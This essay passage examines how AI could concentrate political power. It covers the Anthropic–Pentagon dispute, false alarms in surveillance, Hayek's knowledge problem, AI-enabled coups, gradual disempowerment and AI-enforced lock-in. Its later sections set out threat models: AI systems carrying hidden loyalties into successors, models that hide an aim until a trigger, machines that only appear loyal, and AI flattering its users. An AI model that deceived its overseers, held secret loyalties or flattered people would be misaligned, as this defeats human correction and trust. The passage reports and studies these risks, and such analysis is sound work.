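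Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She added that the department was free to choose its suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

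A federal appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's in a separate case about a designation under a different law. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled for the government, with one judge dissenting. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

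Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. For surveillance, part of the warning is that contracts offer little protection. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so its restriction on surveillance depended on the department keeping its word. Hegseth also had other suppliers to turn to, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time of the ban. Suppliers could slow a government down if most of them refused, but what happened to Anthropic gives others less reason to try.

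### The calibration dilemma

A government that uses software to score people for suspicion must still choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags someone. If it lowers the threshold, it catches more of its opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may turn against it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Better software makes fewer mistakes at any given threshold, but they argue that it cannot remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures.

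When real threats are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a country of ten million contains 1,000 people who are secretly organising a revolt, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 990 organisers and 99,990 innocent people, so only about one in 102 of the people it flags is an organiser. The table adds two stricter thresholds, with invented error rates.

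| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,999 |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A second check can greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, applying it to everyone the low threshold flagged leaves about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people. A third such check would leave about 970 organisers and ten innocent people. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is an organiser by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.99/0.01 = 99. The odds are 1 to 9,999 before any check, about 1 to 101 after the first, 1 to 1 after the second and 97 to 1 after the third.

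In practice the checks would rarely be independent. Suppose the detector flags a journalist because she calls many activists. A second program that reads her messages will find her discussing protests, and may flag her for the same underlying reason. If half the innocent people who fool the first check also fool the second, the police are left with nearly 50,000 of them. A different kind of evidence, such as an officer's visit, would help more but take more work. If officers spent a day on each of the 100,980 people flagged at first, the work would occupy about 460 of them for a year. A country of ten million with as many secret police per person as East Germany would have about 55,000, so a police state could easily manage this. The number of false alarms is therefore a strong reason not to arrest everyone a machine flags, but a much weaker reason not to use the machine to decide whom to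 investigate.

### The end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around a sensitive moment, provokes a backlash, and then suddenly loosens it. Their main example is China's attempt to eliminate covid. For nearly three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns, and phone apps assigned people coloured health codes that determined where they could go. Officials had much more to fear from missing an infection than from confining healthy people, so they set a low threshold for confinement. In November 2022 protests spread across the country. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules.

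The case shows that a system that flags too many people can provoke a revolt even under heavy surveillance. But the apps were meant to find people who might be infected, not dissidents, so the case is an indirect test of political policing. The policy was also becoming expensive, and the new Omicron variant spread too fast for lockdowns to contain, so the government might have abandoned it even without the protests. The government relaxed its health controls, but its political surveillance kept working. Police questioned many participants after the demonstrations, and some of them believed that officers had traced them through their phones.

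In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red to stop them from protesting about frozen savings, although the customers were not ill. The resulting outcry led the authorities to punish five officials. Local leaders whose careers depend on preventing protests have a strong incentive to abuse such a system, and central government may find out only when people complain.

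Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite China's national registry of algorithms, where large platforms have had to report since 2022 how their recommendation systems work and update the entries when the systems change. They see the registry as evidence that the state continually struggles over how much error to accept. But it covers systems that could influence public opinion and reveals little about the thresholds police use.

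### When false alarms cost a ruler little

The dilemma is less severe when false alarms provoke less backlash. In Xinjiang, officials sent almost two-thirds of the people flagged in that week of 2017 to camps, and no nationwide protest followed. The victims mostly belonged to a minority that the government had already isolated, and censors kept the news from much of the country. Lockdowns, by contrast, confined members of the majority in the country's richest cities, who could see for themselves what was happening. A ruler who can direct the false alarms at people with few allies may be able to use a very low threshold.

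The government could also read the messages of the 99,990 innocent people more closely or deny them jobs in the civil service, instead of arresting them. Many would never find out that a machine had flagged them, so they would have no reason to protest.

A detector can frighten people even if it is wrong about most of those it flags. In the example above, fewer than 1% of the people flagged were organisers. But someone deciding whether to become an organiser would face a 99% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% if they stayed quiet, which is a powerful reason to stay quiet. This fear would weaken if the system flagged half the population, because keeping out of politics would then offer little safety.

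People may obey even if the detector hardly works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*. A regime benefits when people believe its AI sees everything, whether or not it does. They hope activists can expose the bluff by publicising the system's mistakes. This could work if the system really is weak, but convincing people that nobody is watching becomes much harder once the police catch even a few well-known organisers.

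People who want to resist can adapt instead. Chinese citizens wear masks, write in code and move from public posts to private chats. If these tactics cut the detection rate in the example to 50% at each stage, two independent checks would catch only 250 of the 1,000 organisers and still flag about 1,000 innocent people. But an organiser who avoids phones and public posts will also find it harder to recruit strangers.

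Fear of punishment also deprives a ruler of information. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that people who expect punishment stop saying what they think, so the ruler can no longer tell who is content and who is waiting for a chance to rebel. This is why some authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls. More computing power does not solve the problem if the messages being analysed are all insincere. Purchases, movements and contacts are harder to fake than opinions, so the ruler would still know a good deal about what people do, but less about how they would behave if they stopped being afraid.

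Finally, a regime needs people to carry out its orders, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian's follow-up article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes this point with the phrase "seeing is not enforcing", according to the summary on the Journal of Democracy's page *Jie (Jason) Lian*. The Stasi knew a great deal about the discontent in East Germany in 1989, but on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting there let them pass. A computer can block the sale of a train ticket, but clearing that street would have required police or soldiers willing to do it.

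## Whether one centre could know enough to run a society

Dubarle expected his governing machine to manage the economy and also to outplay citizens. Three years before Dubarle's review, the economist Friedrich Hayek had argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority could know enough to manage an economy. Hayek was writing against socialists who wanted a planning board to direct production, but his objection applies to anyone who wants to run a society from one place.

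### Hayek's argument

1. To use resources well, somebody has to know what people need and what is available to supply it.
2. Much of this is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and millions of people each hold a little of it.
3. Much of it never gets into statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality.
4. It changes from day to day, so a report may be out of date when it arrives.
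5. Therefore, no centre can gather it all in time to act on it, and people on the spot have to make many of the decisions.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later added that people know some things they cannot put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who, when a local businessman asks for more time to repay a loan, senses that something is wrong but cannot list the signs.

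People making local decisions also need some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply most of it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without having to find out why the price rose.

Hayek also had an answer to Dubarle's point about steady bread sales. He thought such totals stay steady largely because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in. A planner who relied on the steady total would still need thousands of bakers and millers to keep making adjustments that don't show up in it.

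### What faster computers solve

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist state could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods in surplus. Thirty years later he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, though he conceded that some economic problems might be too large for any computer.

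In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) worked out how many computing steps planning could take. In the simplest version, a planner chooses the quantities of n goods to get the highest weighted total, subject to m limits, such as the available steel and labour. The best upper bound Shalizi had on the number of steps was proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, this bound grows as n^3.5 for a given ε.

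The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each place. With a thousand places, the problem is a thousand times larger and takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan, with an error of one part in ten thousand instead of one in a million, saves only a third of that time.

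This obstacle has since shrunk. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the number of steps need only grow roughly as n^2.37, which would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about five months. Their result is a theoretical guarantee, not working planning software, but computers have also become much faster since 2012. Including fixed costs, such as those of a flight that costs nearly as much empty as full, makes the calculation harder again, because there is no general method for finding the best plan quickly in such cases. But real markets do not find the best plan either. A shortage of computing power is therefore a poor reason to think central planning will always fail.

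Faster computers don't fix false figures. If a factory manager understates what the factory can make in order to get an easy target, the computer will base its plan on the understated figure. A computer also can't work out for itself what the plan should aim at. Somebody has to decide how many nappies a towel is worth, and make similar decisions for every other good. Shalizi points out that a dictator is no better than anyone else at forming real preferences about millions of products, and would have to leave nearly all of these choices to officials. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials would still fill in the details.

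A private firm avoids this difficulty because it can aim at profit. Relying on profit is also open to objection, because prices reflect only what people with money want. As Shalizi says, people can starve in a market because feeding them is less profitable than supplying the rich.

### Local knowledge that AI might collect

Lange's computer needed somebody to supply the figures. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could collect much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought could not be centralised. A shopkeeper used to know best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a supermarket's head office can now find this out from its till records. AI can also learn skills from recordings of skilled people at work, including skills they could not explain.

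Brynjolfsson and Hitzig set out the consequences in a model of a firm with N branches, whose head office can handle information from K of them. Coordination by head office multiplies the value of a branch manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone can achieve a share α of the uncoordinated value. If local knowledge cannot move, the managers should own their branches. If it can move, central ownership is certain to be better when

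λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.2 and head office can handle only 50, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office handle all 100, a factor just above 1.2 is enough.

Retailing moved in this direction before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

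These firms show that one office can direct thousands of shops, but not that it could direct a whole economy. Walmart plans using prices it does not set alone, and it learns of its mistakes when customers go elsewhere. A planner without competitors or market prices would lack both kinds of information.

Cosmos Institute raises a deeper objection, that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's market research found no demand for a cassette player that could not record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. Better data on existing tastes would not have settled whether they would, and behavioural models tend to do worst on such unfamiliar questions. A planner could run experiments too, but would have to give up some control by letting people try ideas that the centre thought were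 bad.

### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two governments tried to manage an economy by computer during the Cold War. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began work on the Soviet network OGAS in 1962. He wanted a main computing centre in Moscow, about 200 more in other large cities, and up to 20,000 local points in factories and offices, connected by telephone lines. In the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes it as a network for managing all the information in the command economy. It was to be hierarchical but decentralised, so not everything would have gone through Moscow.

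OGAS never went into operation. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the government refused the necessary funding in 1970. Ministries and factories instead built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

Cosmos Institute attributes the refusal to cost, but Peters blames competition between self-interested institutions. Gerovitch (2008), in *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, likewise follows the proposals through the many Party and government agencies that debated and revised them. The political explanation is more convincing. Soviet computers were poor and the network would have been very expensive, but the military got its own networks for air and missile defence. Moscow lacked information partly because ministries benefited from keeping their figures to themselves. They could hide spare stocks and missed targets, which a shared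 network might have exposed.

Chile's Project Cybersyn was much smaller, and part of it worked. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was nationalising industry, hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer. His team connected factories to Santiago by telex, a system for sending typed messages over wires, and used a single mainframe computer there. Factories sent a few figures, such as output and absences, and a program looked for unusual changes. The program was supposed to warn the factory first, and higher officials only if the factory failed to fix the problem in time. The team also built a futuristic control room, but the government never used it for regular decisions.

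The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to pressure Allende. Officials exchanged up to 2,000 messages a day to find out which roads were open, where goods were short and which trucks were still running. This helped the government survive the strike, but it relied more on fast communication than on advanced computing. According to the historian Eden Medina, by May 1973 the system included about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned half of that sector's revenue. The system could do little about the inflation and black markets that were damaging the economy.

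The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and abandoned the project. Politics therefore stopped both systems before either could test Hayek's argument properly. Cybersyn would have been an odd test in any case, because Beer wanted factories to solve most problems themselves.

### What frightened officials report

Dictators find it especially hard to learn what is going on, because subordinates who fear punishment report good news. During Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, officials competed to announce enormous harvests. China claimed to have harvested 375 million tonnes of grain in 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from villages based on such reports, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed.

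Repression can make the problem worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which a dictator who represses people is safer today but has more to fear from losing power later. The dictator therefore appoints loyal people rather than competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely.

A central government can get round some dishonest officials by using machines to collect information directly. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when China replaced local officials' air-pollution readings with automatic monitors that reported straight to the central government. Recorded levels of fine dust rose by 35% and stayed higher, presumably because officials had been understating them. Some officials then tampered with the monitors. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton gauze into them to lower the readings, and a court convicted them in 2017.

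The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted in 2018 that AI could turn the dictator's wish to concentrate all information in one place from a handicap into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning cannot repair data that officials and citizens have reason to falsify. They also expected machine learning's errors to last longer under a dictatorship. People in a democracy can protest or sue if a hiring program is biased against them, but where criticism is dangerous, the ruler may never hear of the bias.

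The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument. Crooked Timber describes how he took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive posts. His abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression. People had stopped posting the kind of content it needed to learn from. Adding more censored data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the government did not censor, improved its accuracy significantly.

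Repression makes AI worse, but a dictatorship can offset some of the damage by using data from countries where people speak freely. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang (2023) warns that autocracies gain from data they collect in democracies. Language models learn from text written all over the world, so they have probably reduced the weakness that Yang found. Foreign posts can help a censor recognise what angry citizens would write, but they don't show how many of the country's own citizens are angry and silent.

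In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari wrote more than he had before about the dangers to dictators themselves. He compares a ruler who relies on an AI for information to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what reached him. The AI, or whoever controlled it, could deceive the ruler in the same way. An independent body could check the AI, but one independent enough to do so would also limit the ruler's power.

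An AI adviser has one advantage over a courtier because it has no family to protect. Training can still make it flatter the ruler, as training briefly made ChatGPT flatter its users. A ruler could compare systems from different suppliers, but would then depend on engineers daring to pass on answers such as "the war is going badly".

### The global brain

Some writers imagine all the people and computers on the internet as a "global brain", a single system that processes information and thinks without any centre. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher who helped to develop the idea, proposed with Johan Bollen in 1996 that the web could learn as a brain does. The link between two pages would grow stronger as more readers went from one to the other, much as a synapse can strengthen with use. If readers often went from page A to B and then to C, the web would add a direct link from A to C.

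Proponents claim that such a network can solve problems none of its members could solve alone, and that nobody can command it because its intelligence is spread throughout. Critics fear mass surveillance and a loss of individuality. Proponents answer that a group thinks well only if its members stay varied and independent. That is often true, as the earlier example of 101 voters showed, and it is a reason to want variety, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's owners will protect it.

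Even if readers' clicks created every link in Heylighen's web, the company that runs the software could hide one page, or record who visits it, and leave readers to organise everything else. It would not need to understand the whole network to do this, so the claim that nobody can command the network is also less reassuring than it sounds.

States can use the network's physical connections in a similar way. During mass protests in January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and about nine-tenths of the country's networks soon became unreachable. The protests continued, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. A government with access to the same connections could have read messages and blocked selected ones, which would have angered people outside the protests less.

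AI may partly centralise a network that has no ruler. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, doubts that even a very powerful language model could capture the dispersed knowledge Hayek described. But he can easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly warn that AI firms are becoming gatekeepers of public debate. Such a firm could decide what millions of people learn about a strike at a factory, even if it didn't know how to run the factory.

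### Preventing opposition takes less knowledge

A planner who wants to keep a city's bakeries running well has to know about flour, ovens, deliveries and tastes in every district. The police need to know much less to stop the bakers from organising against the government, mainly who is calling the meetings. Mistakes also hinder the police less. Flour sent to the wrong bakery makes no bread where people need it, but arresting the wrong baker may still make the others more frightened.

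Chinese censorship follows this distinction to some extent. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that censors left up much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action, even when those posts supported the government. Leaving up the criticism also lets leaders learn about unpopular officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat and Weibo turned to AI when there were too many posts for people to review. A program can delete the time and place of a march without determining what would satisfy the marchers.

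Rulers who only want to prevent opposition still need some knowledge. Yang's results suggest that their software may miss new kinds of dissent, especially in a crisis, when people say things they have not dared to say before. But rulers can leave the most demanding task, coordinating the economy, to other people. China's Communist Party leaves much of that coordination to firms and prices while it polices politics. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to planning everything from one centre, but the limits on knowledge it describes do little to prevent tyranny.

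A ruler may even stay in power while running the country disastrously. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and the Kim family kept control of North Korea through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Both regimes still had to feed and pay enough soldiers and officials to stay in power, but this took far less food and information than feeding everyone.

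## How control could pass to a few people and stay there

Every ruler so far, including the Kims in North Korea, has needed soldiers to fight, officials to pass on orders and workers to produce wealth to tax, and any of these people can refuse. A ruler whose machines could do their jobs would need almost no one's agreement.

### The people a ruler needs

Refusals to obey orders protect democracies too. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the members dragged out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 members had voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

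Large projects also depend on people's willingness to take part. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. With enough capable AI, a small group could do as much without convincing a large workforce that the work was acceptable. However, workers can restrain an employer only if they know what is going on and can act on it. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know that they were building a bomb, so their numbers gave the public little protection.

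A plot is much safer for the plotters when it needs fewer people. Suppose a coup requires 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. All 20 will go along only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the coup needs only three officers, the chance rises to about 73%. Copies of a single AI model would mostly respond to an order in the same way, so their decisions would not be independent. If the model has a 90% chance of obeying, there is a roughly 90% chance that ten thousand copies will all obey. Likewise, if the model were reliably trained to refuse, every copy would refuse.

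Present AI cannot replace an army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about future systems that surpass the best human experts and can run robots. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might cut to below $1. Until machines can repair power lines and run chip factories, a ruler will still depend on the people who do this work.

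### Which humans are in control

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for humans to stay in control of AI. That demand could be met even if one person held all the control. If robot police carried out a dictator's every order, AI would be under human control, but nobody else in the country would have any power.

Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, but it can also give a dictator more dependable police. Forethought expects a risk of coups whether or not researchers learn to make AI do what its operators want. If they fail, plotters might use a system that only appeared loyal and then lose power to it.

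Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, much as a soldier can, but its operators would then have less control over it. Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed partly over this. A government can reasonably object to a supplier's restrictions, though its population might one day depend on them for protection.

### Seizing power

Forethought describes several ways AI could make coups easier, even in established democracies. An AI workforce might be loyal to a leader instead of the law. In one scenario, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers because of tension with a rival country. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders from the head of state.

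AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which could pass it on, eventually to systems that a government buys. In small demonstrations, researchers have already built models that hide an aim until a particular signal appears. Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design or hacking.

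A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because the other forces stayed out of the way. But 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and all of these routes need much better AI than existed in 2025. Secret loyalties would also have to go undetected in tests by outsiders and rival companies. The most plausible danger is probably a head of state who openly insists that the army's machines obey the commander-in-chief. That leader would already have legal authority over the army and could present the demand as ordinary discipline.

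Plotters who took over one government would still be far from controlling the world. Even the United States, which has the world's largest economy, earns only about a quarter of the world's income.

### Becoming too rich to restrain

A company or country might instead grow so rich that others could no longer restrain it. According to 80,000 Hours, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of world output in just under 25 years.

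*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how even a small head start could become decisive. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if their growth rates keep rising, the leader pulls away, even if the follower later goes through exactly the same stages. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader is then e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower, which is about 20 times when t is 1 and nearly 150 times when t is 2.

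In this model, the follower cannot copy the leader's inventions, buy its products or refuse to sell it anything, though real followers can do all three. A leader would need other countries' minerals, machines and customers for at least part of those 25 years, and those countries would have a strong reason to bargain together once they saw what was happening. If the leader were a company, a government could also tax it, break it up or nationalise it.

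But that government might be reluctant to act if it depended on the company. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies pay most federal taxes by 2032, and the president drops an attempt to block a merger after the companies' own AI systems predict an economic collapse. Large taxpayers already lobby in much the same way. The new difficulty would be that the government had no other experts good enough to check the prediction.

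### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which nobody has to plan a takeover. It starts from the fact that modern economies depend mostly on people's work and spending. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Cafés sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI does most of the work and governments do not redistribute the income, people will have less to spend and companies will have less reason to make what they want. A company that keeps its human staff out of kindness may lose its business to a competitor that does not.

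Governments might change in a similar way. They have educated their citizens and given them votes partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government that got its money from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and little from taxing its people.

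Political scientists disagree about how much oil helps dictators. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that it had hindered democracy since about 1980, after governments took most of the profits from foreign oil companies. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it will probably harm democracy most where the government collects it directly and elections are already weak.

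Pensioners are evidence against the theory that people lose political influence once they stop being economically useful. Most do little paid work, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. But soldiers, judges and officials expect to grow old too, so they would be unlikely to help take the vote away from pensioners. Nobody knows whether votes would be as secure if machines did those jobs.

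Culture could also drift in ways that harm people. Ideologies that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it hurt people. This is more speculative than their account of the economy because it depends on AI systems passing ideas to one another with little human involvement.

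Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people make fewer and fewer of the decisions, though they may grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Attempts to stop control from passing to a few people, or from staying with them, can make people more vulnerable in another way. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy food, but the government can threaten to stop paying anyone who joins a protest. The remedy works only while citizens can control the government.

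*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A technical setback or a war that cut off chip supplies would give people more time to respond. The scenarios also don't have to end with a few people in charge. The owners of AI companies might hold power, or they might rely on their AI advisers so heavily that they controlled little themselves.

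### Why dictatorships have not lasted

A few people could seize power and later lose it. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or have just been unlucky. If they were unlucky, a future regime could learn from their mistakes.

In extracts published before the book (Econlib, 2005), Caplan called succession "the key to longevity". The Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin's death in 1953, and after Mao died in 1976 Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. A regime could try to raise more faithful successors, but while freer countries exist, it has to let its most able people learn from them or fall behind, and those people may lose their faith. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Mikhail Gorbachev's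 reforms, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada.

The data seem at first to contradict Caplan. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 deaths of dictators in office between 1946 and 2012 and concluded that such a death rarely leads to a new regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in another way, such as a coup or civil war. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that even regimes built around one person survive that person's death about 80% of the time. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) classified the endings of more than 1,900 regimes and found that a leader's natural death was the rarest cause.

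But these studies count a regime as surviving if the same group or the same basic rules remain in place. The Soviet and Chinese regimes both survived the deaths Caplan discusses, yet life under them changed enormously. A year is also a short time over which to judge survival. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections 19 months later.

Small risks add up over long periods. If a regime has an 87% chance of surviving each succession, and each ruler lasts 20 years, it has about a 50% chance of surviving the five successions in a century. Its chance of surviving the fifty in a thousand years is about one in a thousand, even if nothing else threatens it. To last for millennia, a regime would have to remove the risk from succession almost entirely.

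About half of regime changes replace one autocracy with another, according to *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). A population could therefore be locked into dictatorship even if individual dictators lost power.

### An heir that never changes its mind

In a report on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could solve the problem of succession. They think AGI systems could preserve a detailed set of goals, and an institution run by these systems could pursue those goals for millions of years or longer.

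Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how a government might use AI to keep its constitution in force. The government writes the constitution, trains an AI to enforce it, and gives the AI the power to do so. It keeps copies of the original AI in several places. Working versions will change as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original to check that their goals still match the original's.

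Copying can preserve a digital file much more reliably than people preserve a tradition. An institution might keep five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and restore them all to the majority version every year. It would lose the original only if at least three copies suffered the same damage in one year, and the chance of three or more being damaged at all is about one in 100,000. With eleven copies, the yearly chance of a majority being damaged is about one in two billion. The true risk would be higher, because a single fault in the software that compares the copies could ruin them all at once.

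An AI's files are easier to preserve than the policy it was built to enforce. The AI may have learned something slightly different from what its makers intended, and perfect copies would keep the mistake. The AI would also have to apply an old constitution to unfamiliar problems. For example, a rule from 1850 about who may own a printing press doesn't clearly settle who may run a website. The original AI could decide how its makers would have extended the rule, but it might misjudge a much more capable successor that had reason to deceive it.

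A dictator would also have to trust the machine, because it could remove him if it controlled the army while he was alive. If it were to take control only after his death, his ministers might switch it off first. An emulation of the dictator would face the same opposition, and the technology is much further off. Still, a machine successor is the clearest way AI could give a regime something no human institution has had, an heir with exactly the founder's aims.

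### Coups, revolts and bankruptcy

Regimes have more often fallen to people close to the ruler. In the data of Djuve and colleagues, which include democracies, regimes most often ended through coups or through changes guided by the people in power. A ruler with robot soldiers would have fewer people to fear, because there would be no ambitious generals. But each person who remained a threat, such as someone who installed the robots' updates, could do much more damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that hackers who broke into an automated army could take control of it.

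A ruling group that relied on machines could still decide to reform. Taiwan's president Chiang Ching-kuo ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in education helped Taiwan and South Korea become democracies. A government that no longer needed educated workers might stop educating people, leaving fewer citizens able to press for reform.

AI could reduce the threat of popular revolt more than any other. In Djuve and colleagues' data, about a fifth of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, many because of uprisings. Facial recognition already seems to reduce unrest, and automation would weaken strikes, since workers cannot stop production if machines do the work. Machines could also fire on a crowd like the one the police let through in Leipzig.

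Poverty and slow growth make regimes more likely to fall, and poor countries are especially prone to uprisings. If AI made a country rich, its ruler could buy off discontent. A ruler who ran the economy badly because he lacked the knowledge Hayek described might still survive if he kept enough money for chips and electricity. But most rulers who replaced their soldiers with AI would depend on foreign suppliers instead of on soldiers, because one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips.

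### War, and a world with only one power

Foreign armies have ended many regimes, especially in the Napoleonic and world wars. AI could make a dictatorship more or less likely to lose a war, depending on which side had the better systems. It could permanently remove the threat of defeat by a foreign power only if one power came to dominate the world.

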